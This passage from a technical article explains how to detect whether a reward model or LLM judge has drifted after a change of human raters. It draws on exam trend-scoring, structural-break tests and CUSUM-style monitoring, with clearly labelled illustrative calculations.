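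A change of procedure or interface can rule out a comparison. NCES, the US statistics agency responsible for NAEP, has no figures comparing scorers across years for the 2008 arts test because the scoring procedures had changed. It also has none for the 2011 writing test because pupils took it on computers for the first time.

Recording the times of ratings as well as the dates lets an analyst distinguish a rater who became harsher during the day from one who was harsh throughout. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, recorded when each reader of exam essays started and finished each packet.

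### Three comparisons

Each of the following comparisons holds most things fixed so that a difference has few possible causes.

| Design | Items | Who judges them | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | Fixed items with frozen human labels | The current LLM judge, repeatedly | A changed judge |
| Bridging sample | The same items for both pools | Old raters and new raters | A changed rater population |
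| Retained panel | Old items and new items | A group of old raters | Changed content |

Suppose a reward model agreed with the old raters on 72% of comparisons between the old model's responses, and now agrees with the new raters on 67% of comparisons between the new model's responses. Either of these patterns could lie behind the fall:

| Agreement with the reward model | If the raters caused the fall | If the content caused it |
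|---|---|---|
| Old raters, old items | 72% | 72% |
| New raters, old items | 67% | 72% |
| Old raters, new items | 72% | 67% |
| New raters, new items | 67% | 67% |

A team that changes vendors without collecting overlapping ratings has only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns. A bridging sample of old items provides the second row, and a retained panel the third.

Both middle rows could also stay at 72% while the bottom row falls. That would happen if the new raters disliked something that only the new model does, such as ending every answer with a question, so the bridging sample should also include some new items. The panel should judge some old items again to check whether the old raters have changed, though some reversals are normal, as in the kidney-allocation study.

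*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the anchor set as a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the team sets aside before monitoring starts and keeps out of all other calibration. The current judge scores one of these items at regular intervals during its ordinary work. A product update changes the incoming items but not the anchors, so only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them.

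The anchor set has to be fairly large to catch a subtle change. Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor check for every 20 ordinary items, Li's running test (an e-process) caught the switch in 4 of 60 simulated runs. With 200 anchors and a check for every five items, it caught the switch in all 60. On a second dataset, of summaries, the test caught it in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set.

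Anchor checks matter most for judges hosted by another company, since the provider can change the model without notice. A lab that runs its own reward model can confirm that the weights file has not changed.

### Why frozen labels can't reveal a change of raters

The agreement rate on an anchor set is

share of anchor items on which the judge's current answer matches the old raters' stored label

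This calculation doesn't use the new raters' opinions. In the earlier example, 56% of the old pool preferred response A, so the stored label is A, and a judge that picks A agrees with it. After the change of vendor, 54% of raters prefer B, but the judge still picks A and the label is still A, so the agreement rate doesn't change. The anchor score could stay steady for months while the judge moved further from the preferences of the people it is supposed to represent.

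The score can mislead even a team that has fixed the problem. If the team retunes the judge to match the new raters, the judge will start picking B, and its agreement with the frozen labels will fall. Li's method would correctly detect that the judge had changed, but the team would be wrong to conclude that it had become worse. Li accepts that interpreting the score depends on the labels remaining a valid reference.

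Once the new raters judge the items in an anchor set, the team can use those items to learn about the raters too. If it has kept the old raters' individual votes, it needs only this one new round of ratings to use the anchor set as a bridging sample.

### How exam programmes rescore old answers

Exam programmes have long dealt with changing raters. When a test reuses an essay question, marks may rise because the pupils are better or because the scorers are more lenient. To separate these two causes, programmes have the current scorers re-mark a sample of answers from the earlier sitting. This is called trend scoring.

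TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, collects overlapping ratings on a large scale. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. For each selected question, each country receives 200 answers that its own pupils gave in the previous round. Everyone who scores those questions has to take part, so the sample can't go only to the best scorers. The scorers mark the old answers during normal scoring, using the same scoring guide as before, and analysts compare the new marks with those stored from the previous round.

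Even stable scoring doesn't produce 100% agreement, so the result needs a baseline. In *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*, Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues (2025) report that the 2023 scorers gave the same marks as the 2019 scorers on 88% to 96% of answers, depending on the subject and grade. Two scorers from the same country in 2023 agreed on 94% to 97%. Scorers from different countries, marking the same English answers, agreed on 83% to 94%, which may be a better baseline when annotation work moves abroad.

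As a rule of thumb, NCES says agreement across years should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year for questions with two or three possible points, and within 10 percentage points for questions with four to six. Those limits are loose for an AI team, which would want to know about a fall of 5 percentage points in agreement.

A plain agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of a change, because random mistakes and a shared shift towards strictness both lower it. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, measured the direction on a US licensing test for new educators, which has 80 multiple-choice questions and seven written tasks that count for 30% of the total. When two versions of the test were reused, the new scorers marked a random sample of old written answers mixed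 in with the new ones. The sample covered 532 people for version A and 547 for version B.

| Average total score | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Old candidates, old scorers | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Old candidates, new scorers | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| New candidates, new scorers | 83.8 | 82.9 |

The middle row shows that stricter scoring accounted for 0.84 points, more than half, of the new candidates' apparent 1.4-point decline from the old ones on version A. On version B, more lenient scoring accounted for 0.72 points of an apparent 1.7-point improvement. The new scorers were stricter mainly with average answers on version A and more lenient mainly with weak answers on version B.

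Ignoring the change of scorers produced typical errors of 0.91 and 0.75 points, and the testing programme considers half a point large. Having one new scorer, rather than two, rescore each old answer kept the error between 0.27 and 0.41 points. But the practical harm was small, since at least 97% of pass-or-fail decisions stayed the same even without rescoring.

In other exam programmes, the size of the shift has varied widely. Li and Brown (2013) found differences no larger than chance would produce in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that three years of drift changed pupils' results by less than one point on scales spanning more than 400 points. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng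 and colleagues found shifts large enough to change which proficiency level pupils reached, with no consistent direction across grades or subjects. A team therefore can't assume that its next change of raters will have the same effect as the last one.

All of this evidence concerns exams, which have a written standard that is supposed to stay fixed, so a stricter scorer is an error to correct. If a lab's target is what its current users prefer, a shift between rater pools may be what it needs to learn. NAEP uses answers from earlier years to decide whether new scorers are ready to start, but a lab that trained preference raters to reproduce the old pool's choices would erase the difference that the bridging sample is meant to measure.

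### How many comparisons, and how many raters

OpenAI's early reward models predicted about 72% of choices by the labellers who had trained them. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall from 72% to 67%, with an 80% chance of catching a real fall of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two pools judge different items and every comparison is independent, each pool needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.67 × 0.33) / (0.72 − 0.67)² ≈ 1,330 comparisons

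The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Smaller falls take many more comparisons to detect. A fall from 72% to 70%, about what OpenAI found with held-out labellers, would require roughly 8,100 comparisons per pool.

When each rater does several comparisons, the team needs more of them. The number rises by a factor called the design effect, which is the denominator of the earlier formula for raters in vendor teams:

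design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's results. With 25 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The team then needs about 2,900 comparisons per pool, from about 117 people.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the required sample size is sensitive to it. POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings imply a correlation of about 0.25, which would raise the design effect to 7 and the required sample size to about 9,300. Pairwise choices are probably less correlated, because a harsh rater is harsh about both responses, but a team should estimate its own correlation in a pilot.

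Giving both pools the same items reduces the number. If there are no ties, then whenever an old and a new rater disagree about a pair, the proxy must agree with exactly one of them. Pairs on which they agree can't contribute to the gap between the pools. The number of items therefore depends on d, the share on which an old and a new rater disagree:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

If they disagree on 25% of items, the team needs about 780 items, each judged by one old and one new rater. Combining this with the design effect, again with a correlation of 0.05, gives the following numbers:

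| Comparisons per rater | Per pool, different items | Per pool, same items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,330 | 780 |
| 5 | 1,590 | 1,040 |
| 25 | 2,920 | 2,370 |

Sharing items saves about 550 comparisons per pool in every row, because it removes the effect of differences between items but not between people. When each rater does 25 comparisons, that saving is only 19%. Spreading the work across more raters saves more comparisons. On shared items, about 210 people doing five comparisons each give the same power as 95 people doing 25 each, with fewer than half the comparisons. The extra people need training, though, so which design is cheaper depends on the vendor's prices.

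The retained panel can be much smaller because the same people judge both the old and the new items, so each person's tendency to disagree with the proxy cancels out. About 50 old raters, each judging 25 old and 25 new items, could detect the same 5-point gap. This assumes that each rater's tendency to disagree with the proxy is the same for old and new items.

These numbers apply to an average over many items. Detecting a change on a single pair, such as the fall from 56% to 46% in the earlier example, would take about 390 ratings of that pair from each pool. A bridging sample can show that the new raters differ on, for example, medical questions, but not which individual answers they would reverse.

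### Choosing the items

A bridging sample is safest when drawn at random from the items the proxy ordinarily scores. Choosing items by their old ratings can make a change appear where there is none.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are acceptable, and every rater, old or new, makes a mistake 10% of the time. A team picks 100 answers that an old rater marked acceptable and 100 that an old rater marked unacceptable. Because most of the model's answers are acceptable, many in the second group are acceptable answers that the old rater marked wrongly. When new raters judge all 200, they will mark about 122 as acceptable. They will seem more lenient by 11 percentage points, even though they apply the same standards as the old raters.

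Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem in a large simulation. When they chose equal numbers of answers from each score level, the usual significance test gave far too many false alarms. The test was reliable only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original data. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) notes that the same problem arises when an automated scoring engine replaces either group of raters.

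Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy uses a second score from the first occasion. They take answers that the first old scorer gave the same score, such as a 2, and compare another old scorer's marks on them with the new scorers' marks. If the first score was a mistake, the other old scorer and the new scorers are equally likely to disagree with it. In the simulation, this kept the average false-alarm rate to about 2% however they chose the answers. An AI team can do the same if two old raters judge each item independently before they leave.

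Keeping only items on which the old raters agreed with the proxy biases the comparison against new raters. The old agreement rate on those items is 100% by construction, so any new pool of raters will look worse, and so would the old raters if they judged the items again.

The sample should also cover the full range of difficulty. In *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) simulated sets of answers that most or all scorers mark, and the results favoured large sets that represent the whole score scale. For pairwise comparisons, this means including both obvious choices and close pairs, where the preference margin is small. The sample should include extra close pairs because a change in the mix of raters can flip their results. This won't bias the overall figure if the team records each item's chance of selection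 and weights the results accordingly.

### Leaked and ageing items

An anchor set stops working if the proxy learns its answers. This can happen when a lab retrains its reward model on every rating it holds, copies anchor items into a judge's prompt as worked examples, or takes its anchors from a public dataset that the judge's developer has also used. Exams have a similar weakness. Liao and colleagues warn that test takers remember simple essay questions, so later candidates may know them in advance, which would bias the comparison.

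A modest leak of anchor labels into training can hide a real decline. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 75% of anchors. A new version agrees on only 70% of unfamiliar items but has memorised the labels of a fifth of the anchors. Its measured agreement is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, so a 5-point fall looks like a 1-point improvement. To guard against this, a team can exclude the anchors' prompts from training entirely, rather than only the anchor pairs, and keep a reserve set that it rarely uses. If the judge does much better on the regular set than on the reserve, a leak is likely.

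Items also go out of date. The right answer to a question about tax thresholds changes, and a response that impressed people two years ago may now seem clumsy. TIMSS checks whether each repeated question has become easier or harder since the previous round, and flags those whose difficulty has changed in the same way across countries. A lab could flag items on which its retained panel's votes have moved sharply, and remove those whose facts have changed.

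Replacing the whole set at once would make later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones. It is better to replace perhaps a quarter at a time and have the same judge score the outgoing and incoming items together, so that the team knows how much of any change in the average comes from the new items. If the new vendor labels each replacement, the set gradually becomes a mixture of two populations' preferences, and the judge's agreement with the labels can change because the labels have changed.

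### When the old raters have gone

A team that didn't collect overlapping ratings before the change can still have new raters judge old items, if it kept the items and the individual ratings. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports that in 2020, scorers marked 1,000 answers to each of three reading questions, all given by nine-year-olds in 2012. The new scores matched the stored ones on 77%, 93% and 83% of answers.

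This comparison measures how the new raters' current judgments differ from the old raters' past ones. It can't show whether the old raters would have changed their minds since then, or what they would think of a new model's responses. If the team kept only merged labels, it can't tell how often the old raters agreed with one another, so it has no baseline for judging the new raters' disagreement.

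Some of the old raters may still be reachable, as many PRISM participants were, and a lab could ask departing raters for permission to contact them again. Those who return may not be typical of the old group, but the lab can partly check this by comparing their stored ratings with those of the raters who didn't.

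## Testing for a break at a known or unknown date

A team with ratings from before and after a change has to decide whether the proxy has become less accurate or the difference is noise. Econometricians have several tests for this, all designed for data that has already been collected. (A team that checks each batch as it arrives needs a sequential test instead, such as the one Li uses.) No published study has run any of them on a reward model before and after a change of raters, so the reward-model figures below are invented.

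### The Chow test

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a change at a known date, such as the day a new vendor starts. The analyst fits one regression to the whole record, then fits it separately to the data before and after that date. Separate fits always match the data at least as well as a single fit, so the analyst concludes that the relation changed only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

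Retraining a whole reward model on each half would be expensive, and a model with billions of parameters could fit either half closely anyway. It is more practical to run a small regression on the model's output:

P(rater picks A) = sigmoid(b × preference margin)

If the reward model predicts the old raters' choices well, b is close to 1 in their data. If the new raters choose partly at random or care less about what the model rewards, b will be lower in theirs.

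Suppose a team has 2,000 comparisons from the old pool and 500 from the new one, none of them used in training. Fitting a single value of b to all the comparisons gives a total log loss of 1,474.4. Fitting separate values, about 1.0 for the old pool and 0.7 for the new one, gives 1,471.9. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 5.0, which is above the 5% critical value of 3.84 for one extra parameter. At a margin of 1, the new raters have an estimated 67% chance of picking the higher-scoring response, compared with 73% for the old raters.

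The regression can include other features, such as the difference in length between the two responses. If the coefficient on length changes, the new raters value length differently from the old ones. The test can also cover several known dates. The manual for Stata, a statistics program, describes a version that gives each period its own change in the coefficients and tests all the changes together.

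*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) applies the test to ratings, though not to ratings from two periods. It compares how people's and language models' moral judgments change when researchers reword a scenario.

### The forecast-breakdown test

A team may care less about which coefficient changed than about whether the proxy's predictions got worse. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, designed a test for this. It starts from the surprise loss:

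surprise loss = loss on a new observation − average loss on earlier observations

The test statistic is

t = √n × average surprise loss / σ̂

where n is the number of new observations and σ̂ measures how much the losses vary, with an allowance for uncertainty in the earlier average. If the predictions are as good as before, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test is one-sided, because an unexpectedly low loss is not a breakdown, so a value above 1.64 is significant at 5%.

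For a reward model, the natural loss is the log loss:

| | Old pool | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 2,000 | 500 |
| Mean log loss | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The average surprise loss is 0.05. Its standard error is √(0.45²/2,000 + 0.50²/500) = 0.0245, so t is 2.04. The working version of the paper, Giacomini and Rossi (2005), uses a shortcut, multiplying the variance of the new losses by 1 + n/m, where n is the number of new observations and m the number of earlier ones. The shortcut gives almost the same t, 2.00.

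This result is significant only if the comparisons are independent. If each rater did 25 of them and the design effect is 2.2, as in the earlier example, the standard error rises to 0.036 and t falls to about 1.37, which is not significant at the 5% level.

The old model has to stay fixed. If the team retrains it on the new ratings, the model adapts to the new raters and its loss falls again, which hides the change. Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend a fixed model for testing even though refitting usually gives better forecasts. They show that a lasting change in a coefficient produces a step in a fixed model's losses, but only a temporary spike if the analyst keeps refitting the model on recent data.

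The earlier average should also come from ratings that the model never trained on. Giacomini and Rossi use the average loss on the training data, which is too low because the model was fitted to it. In a linear regression with k coefficients and error variance σ², this alone adds about 2kσ²/m to the average surprise loss. They subtract an estimate of this amount. That correction doesn't work for a reward model with far more parameters than ratings, but using held-out ratings from the old pool avoids the problem.

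### What average loss can hide

An ordinary break test can indicate a change in the relation a model describes when only the model's inputs have changed. Giacomini and Rossi simulated an outcome whose relation to unemployment never changed, using actual US unemployment figures as the input. A standard test for unstable coefficients indicated a break in every simulation because unemployment itself was unstable. The forecast-breakdown test correctly indicated that the model was reliable.

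This advantage carries over only partly to log loss, which depends on how close the pairs are. A reward model whose probabilities are exactly right still has an expected loss of 0.37 on pairs with a margin of 2 and 0.66 on pairs with a margin of 0.5. If the share of close pairs rises from 72% to 89%, the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.63 even though the raters haven't changed. A new vendor's first batch could easily raise the loss this way if it contains similar responses from the latest model.

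A bridging sample solves this problem because both pools judge the same items. Without one, the team can subtract the loss that the model's own probability implies, which leaves

excess loss = preference margin × (predicted probability of A − y)

where y is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if the rater picked B. For a well-calibrated model the excess loss averages zero, whatever the mix of close and easy pairs.

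Giacomini and Rossi also found that their test was less likely than ordinary break tests to detect a single permanent change in an average. They measured loss by squared error, which barely rises when a forecast is slightly off its best value. Their test did better when the average kept switching back and forth, and it was the only test they compared that could detect a change in the size of the errors.

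Log loss has a related weakness. With the reward model fixed, the effect of new raters on one pair is

change in expected loss = −(change in the share preferring A) × preference margin

In the earlier example of younger and older raters, this is 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.693 whichever response the raters prefer, so the test is least sensitive on close pairs, where a change of raters is most likely to flip the majority.

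Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. If the new raters support the model's choice 10 points more often on half of the pairs and 10 points less often on the rest, and the margins are the same, the average loss doesn't change. A Chow-type regression can detect this if it includes the feature the new raters value differently. Perron and Yamamoto likewise find that each kind of test can have high power where the other has little, so a team should run both.

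A significant result doesn't necessarily mean the model needs replacing. Giacomini and Rossi point out that outcomes can become noisier while the best forecast stays the same. Careless raters have this effect on a reward model, raising its loss even if it still ranks the responses correctly.

Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to a Phillips curve, a model that predicts US inflation from unemployment and past inflation. Using only the data available to policymakers at the time, they found strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts a year ahead but little at shorter horizons. With revised data covering a longer period, they found some evidence of a breakdown in forecasts one month ahead but none at longer horizons.

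They then regressed the surprise losses on possible causes. Inflation volatility and changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates helped explain them. Forecasts broke down while Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. An AI team could regress its own surprise losses on topic, response length or vendor, but a correlation alone would not establish the cause.

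### A wrong date, or one chosen from the data

Perron and Yamamoto prove that, with a fixed model, squaring the forecast-breakdown statistic gives the standard statistic for one change in the average loss at a known date. In the example, the squared statistic is 2.04² = 4.16, which exceeds the critical value of 3.84. The test therefore compares two averages, and it is less likely to detect a change if the assumed date is wrong.

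Suppose the old vendor had already subcontracted some of the work to the new raters, who supplied 500 of the 2,000 "old" comparisons. If the true average is 0.58 for the old raters and 0.63 for the new ones, the recorded old average will be about 0.593. The apparent rise shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0375, and t falls to about 1.5 even before we adjust for repeated ratings by the same people.

The break date also has to come from outside the data. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score the same policies twice a day for 30 days. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five days shortly before the release of Opus 5.5. Vasilyev had picked out those days by looking at the scores, so comparing them with the rest would have exaggerated the evidence. Vasilyev instead compared all the days before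 the release with all the days from the release onwards. Although the earlier group included four ordinary days, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

A lab would make the same mistake if it looked through a year of ratings, found the worst month and tested whether that month was worse than the others.

### Searching for an unknown date

Sometimes the date of the change is unknown, for instance when a crowdwork platform's membership has turned over without anyone recording it. Donald Andrews's method calculates the known-date statistic at every candidate date and takes the largest value. The search usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the record, because a split there would leave too little data on one side.

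The largest of many statistics will often be high by chance, so it needs a higher critical value. These are the values for one parameter at the 5% level, with the searches taken from the corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*:

| Dates considered | Critical value |
|---|---|
| One known date | 3.84 |
| Middle 70% of the record | 8.68 |
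| Middle 80% | 9.11 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

Andrews obtained the critical values by simulation, and they are slightly too low. *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009) gives 8.86 for the middle 70%.

The reward model's statistic of 4.16 is significant if the team knew the date in advance. If the team searched for the date and 4.16 was the largest value, it is far from significant. With the same standard error, the loss would have to rise by about 0.072 to be significant after a search, compared with 0.048 at a known date. Using the known-date threshold of 3.84 after a search would produce a false alarm more than a third of the time in a large sample. A dated log of vendors and subcontractors is useful because it lets the team test at a known date, where the threshold is lower.

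The search also works poorly for recent changes because it can't place a break in the last 15% of the record. With 2,500 comparisons, that excludes the latest 375.

### Several breaks

A search for one break can miss a temporary change. Suppose a lab uses a substitute vendor for the middle third of the record, and the average loss goes from 0.58 to 0.63 and back to 0.58. The best single split gives averages of 0.58 and 0.605, a difference half the size of the real one.

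*Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a method for finding several break dates at once. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total squared distance between each loss and the average of its segment. The algorithm calculates the error for each possible segment once, then uses those results to find the best combination. A record of 2,500 comparisons contains about 3.1 million segments, but three breaks can divide it in about 2.6 billion ways, too many to check one by one.

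Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the analyst also has to decide how many are real. One approach is to test for a single break, then test each resulting segment for another, and continue until no further break is significant.

Perron and Yamamoto simulated several patterns of change and found that some tests became less likely to detect a change as it grew larger. Only two of the tests they compared avoided this problem in every scenario. Both allowed for more than one break and used a fixed model.

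Statisticians have also developed methods for detecting breaks in pairwise comparisons. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) presents a method for detecting breaks in a Bradley-Terry model, and *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) adds measured characteristics. These methods suit a platform that compares the same chatbots repeatedly, but they are harder to apply to a reward model's ratings because most responses appear in only one or two comparisons.

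### Gradual change

A slow drift can produce a significant break statistic, so a significant result doesn't show that the change was sudden. But break tests are not very good at detecting drift. Suppose the average loss climbs steadily from 0.58 to 0.63 over 10,000 independent comparisons. Splitting the record in the middle gives two averages that differ by 0.025 and a statistic of about 7.1, below the critical value of 8.68. If a straight line is fitted to the same losses, its slope has a t-statistic of about 3.1, well above the critical value of 1.96. Teams should therefore test for a trend as well as a break.

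*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence that raters' standards drift. It covers 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, and includes only models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

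Much of this change happened within groups. The site identifies voters by network address, and among those seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Controlling for the prompts' language, difficulty and content made little difference. These controls were needed because the votes came from new prompts each time, so harder questions could have explained some of the rise.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether changes to the website were responsible. They estimated the jump in "both are bad" votes at 11 major interface changes and at 36 placebo dates. The average jump was 1.6 points in both cases. A lab can check a change of vendor the same way, by calculating its test statistic at many dates when nothing changed. If the statistic on the date of the vendor change is not unusual compared with those values, ordinary fluctuations may explain it.

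People's choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend. A reward model trained on such choices might therefore have stayed accurate while an LLM judge that marks answers as acceptable or unacceptable stopped matching users' judgments. Chen and colleagues tested neither kind of proxy, but their results suggest that a team should test absolute marks and pairwise choices separately.

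Some summaries make a sudden change look gradual. The scores of Mistral's chatbot changed in one step, on the day its interface changed. Vasilyev measured how much each chatbot's scores differed between pairs of days. For Mistral's chatbot, the difference rose steadily with the number of days between them, because days further apart were more likely to fall on opposite sides of the step. A plot of the scores by date makes the step obvious.

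The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues is about the closest published work to a break test on a preference model. They trained models on people's earlier decisions and measured the error on later ones in batches of ten. For some participants, the models' performance got worse over time in three of four settings. But the raters were the same people throughout, and the models predicted choices between patients, not between AI responses.

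### Few raters

If each rater does 25 comparisons, the new pool's 500 comparisons come from only 20 people. The normal approximation behind the t statistic is unreliable with so few raters, but a permutation test avoids it. The analyst calculates each rater's average loss, shuffles the raters between the old and new pools thousands of times, and counts how often the difference between the shuffled pools is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling raters rather than individual comparisons matters because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

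The number of raters also limits how small the p-value can be. There are only 20 ways to divide six raters into two pools of three, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 5%, even if each rater judges 1,000 pairs. With four raters in each pool, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 1.4%.

Ratings from the same week can also resemble each other. In the Chatbot Arena study, the standard error of the monthly trend was 0.07 when Chen and colleagues allowed only for similarities between votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18 when they also allowed for similarities within a week, which is equivalent to having about a sixth as much data. An overlap between vendors is therefore more informative if the team spreads it over several weeks.

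A correction for correlation between neighbouring losses can hide a real break if it uses a single average for the whole record. Perron and Yamamoto explain that a lasting rise in the loss makes neighbouring losses look correlated. The correction then overestimates the noise. Estimating the correlation separately within each pool avoids this.

With few raters, a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In the example with a standard error of 0.036, a one-sided test at 5% has only a 39% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.05. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, describe the same problem at the Bank of England, which had only about 30 quarterly forecast errors from after the 2008 recession. They recommend choosing the significance level by weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed break.

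Suppose a lab considers a rise of 0.05 and no change equally likely. It assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, which would lead it to collect some extra ratings, and a loss of 10 to a missed change.

| Significance level | Chance of a false alarm if nothing changed | Chance of missing a rise of 0.05 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 61% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.6 |

The lab should use the 20% level here. A t of 1.37 would then be enough to justify ordering more ratings, but not retraining the reward model straight away, because retraining on a false alarm would cost much more than ordering unneeded ratings.

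### Breaks confined to one topic

An average over all topics can hide a large change in one of them. On the earlier question about combining two drugs, a reward model that fitted the generalists would have an expected loss 0.34 higher with the pharmacists.

Suppose that medical questions make up 10% of the comparisons, and that the average loss rises by 0.30 on those and not at all on the rest. The overall rise is 0.03, with a t of 1.2. On the medical questions alone, with 200 old comparisons and 50 new ones, t is 3.9. (Both figures assume independent comparisons and the same standard deviations as before.)

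Testing every topic makes false alarms more likely. If a lab tests 20 topics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic needs a p-value below 0.25%, or a t of about 3.0 in a two-sided test. The medical result would still pass, but many smaller changes would not.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the topics it flags. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and so on, and flags every topic up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.01%, 0.4% and 0.6% and the rest are above 5%, this procedure flags three topics and Bonferroni flags one. It is better for deciding which topics to investigate,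 since a false alarm at that stage only leads to some extra checking.

A lab that searches across both topics and dates has to correct for both. With five topics, a Bonferroni correction means testing each at the 1% level, which raises Andrews's critical value for a search over the middle 70% of the record from 8.68 to 12.16. The medical questions have a statistic of about 15, so their break would still be significant.

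These corrections all assume the lab defined its topics before looking at the results. Grouping the items with the largest apparent changes and calling them a topic is unreliable, because many of those changes may be noise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared old and new versions of three LLM judges on the same 220 items and used a second round of scoring to check whether the same items changed again. The reliability of the item-level changes was 0.81 for Gemma, but only 0.33 for Mistral and 0.25 for Qwen. A lab that finds a suspicious topic this way should test it on new ratings.

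## Monitoring a reward model or judge continuously

The break tests described so far are valid when a team runs them once, on ratings it has already collected. A team that receives new ratings every day will want to check its proxy daily, but repeating these tests that often produces false alarms.

If a team tests each day's ratings at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If each test instead uses all the ratings so far, the chance grows more slowly because the tests share data. It still reaches about 19% after ten tests and 37% after 100, and a false alarm is certain if testing continues indefinitely. A Bonferroni correction fixes this only if the team knows in advance how many tests it will run.

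### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a method for continuous checking in 1954, for use in quality control. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each new measurement x, the analyst updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + x − normal value − slack)

The slack allows for noise and is usually half the size of the shift the team wants to detect. An alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. The reset to zero prevents months of good results from offsetting a later decline.

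In this invented example, an LLM judge normally disagrees with raters on 25% of comparisons, and the team wants to detect a rise to 30%. The team checks 300 comparisons a week, using a slack of 2.5 points and a threshold of 5.

| Week | Disagreement | Disagreement − 27.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 24% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 28% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25% | −2.5 | 0 |
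| 5 | 30% | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 29% | +1.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 31% | +3.5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

No week reaches 32.5%, which is three standard errors above normal, a common limit for judging a single result. CUSUM detects the change because three moderately bad weeks came in a row.

The usual measure of false alarms for CUSUM is the average run length, the average number of measurements before a false alarm. Here it is roughly 260 weeks, or five years, and a lasting rise to 30% takes about three weeks to detect. Both figures assume independent comparisons. If each rater does 25 comparisons and the design effect is 2.2, as in earlier examples, the weekly measurements are noisier and false alarms occur about twice a year.

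CUSUM can also use a weight for each comparison instead of a weekly average. The weight is the logarithm of the result's probability after the change divided by its probability before. If the disagreement rate rises from 25% to 30%, each disagreement adds ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.182 and each agreement subtracts 0.069. This works because the average weight is negative before the change and positive after it (*Change Detection Algorithms*). *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) states that no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. That result requires the analyst to know how the data behave both before and after the change, and a team rarely knows what its next raters will be like.

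### Page-Hinkley

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant for teams that don't know the normal value in advance. The documentation of Menelaus, an open-source library for detecting changes in data, sets out the steps, which for a rise in disagreement are:

1. Update the average of all measurements so far.
2. Subtract that average and a slack from the new measurement, and add the result to a running sum.
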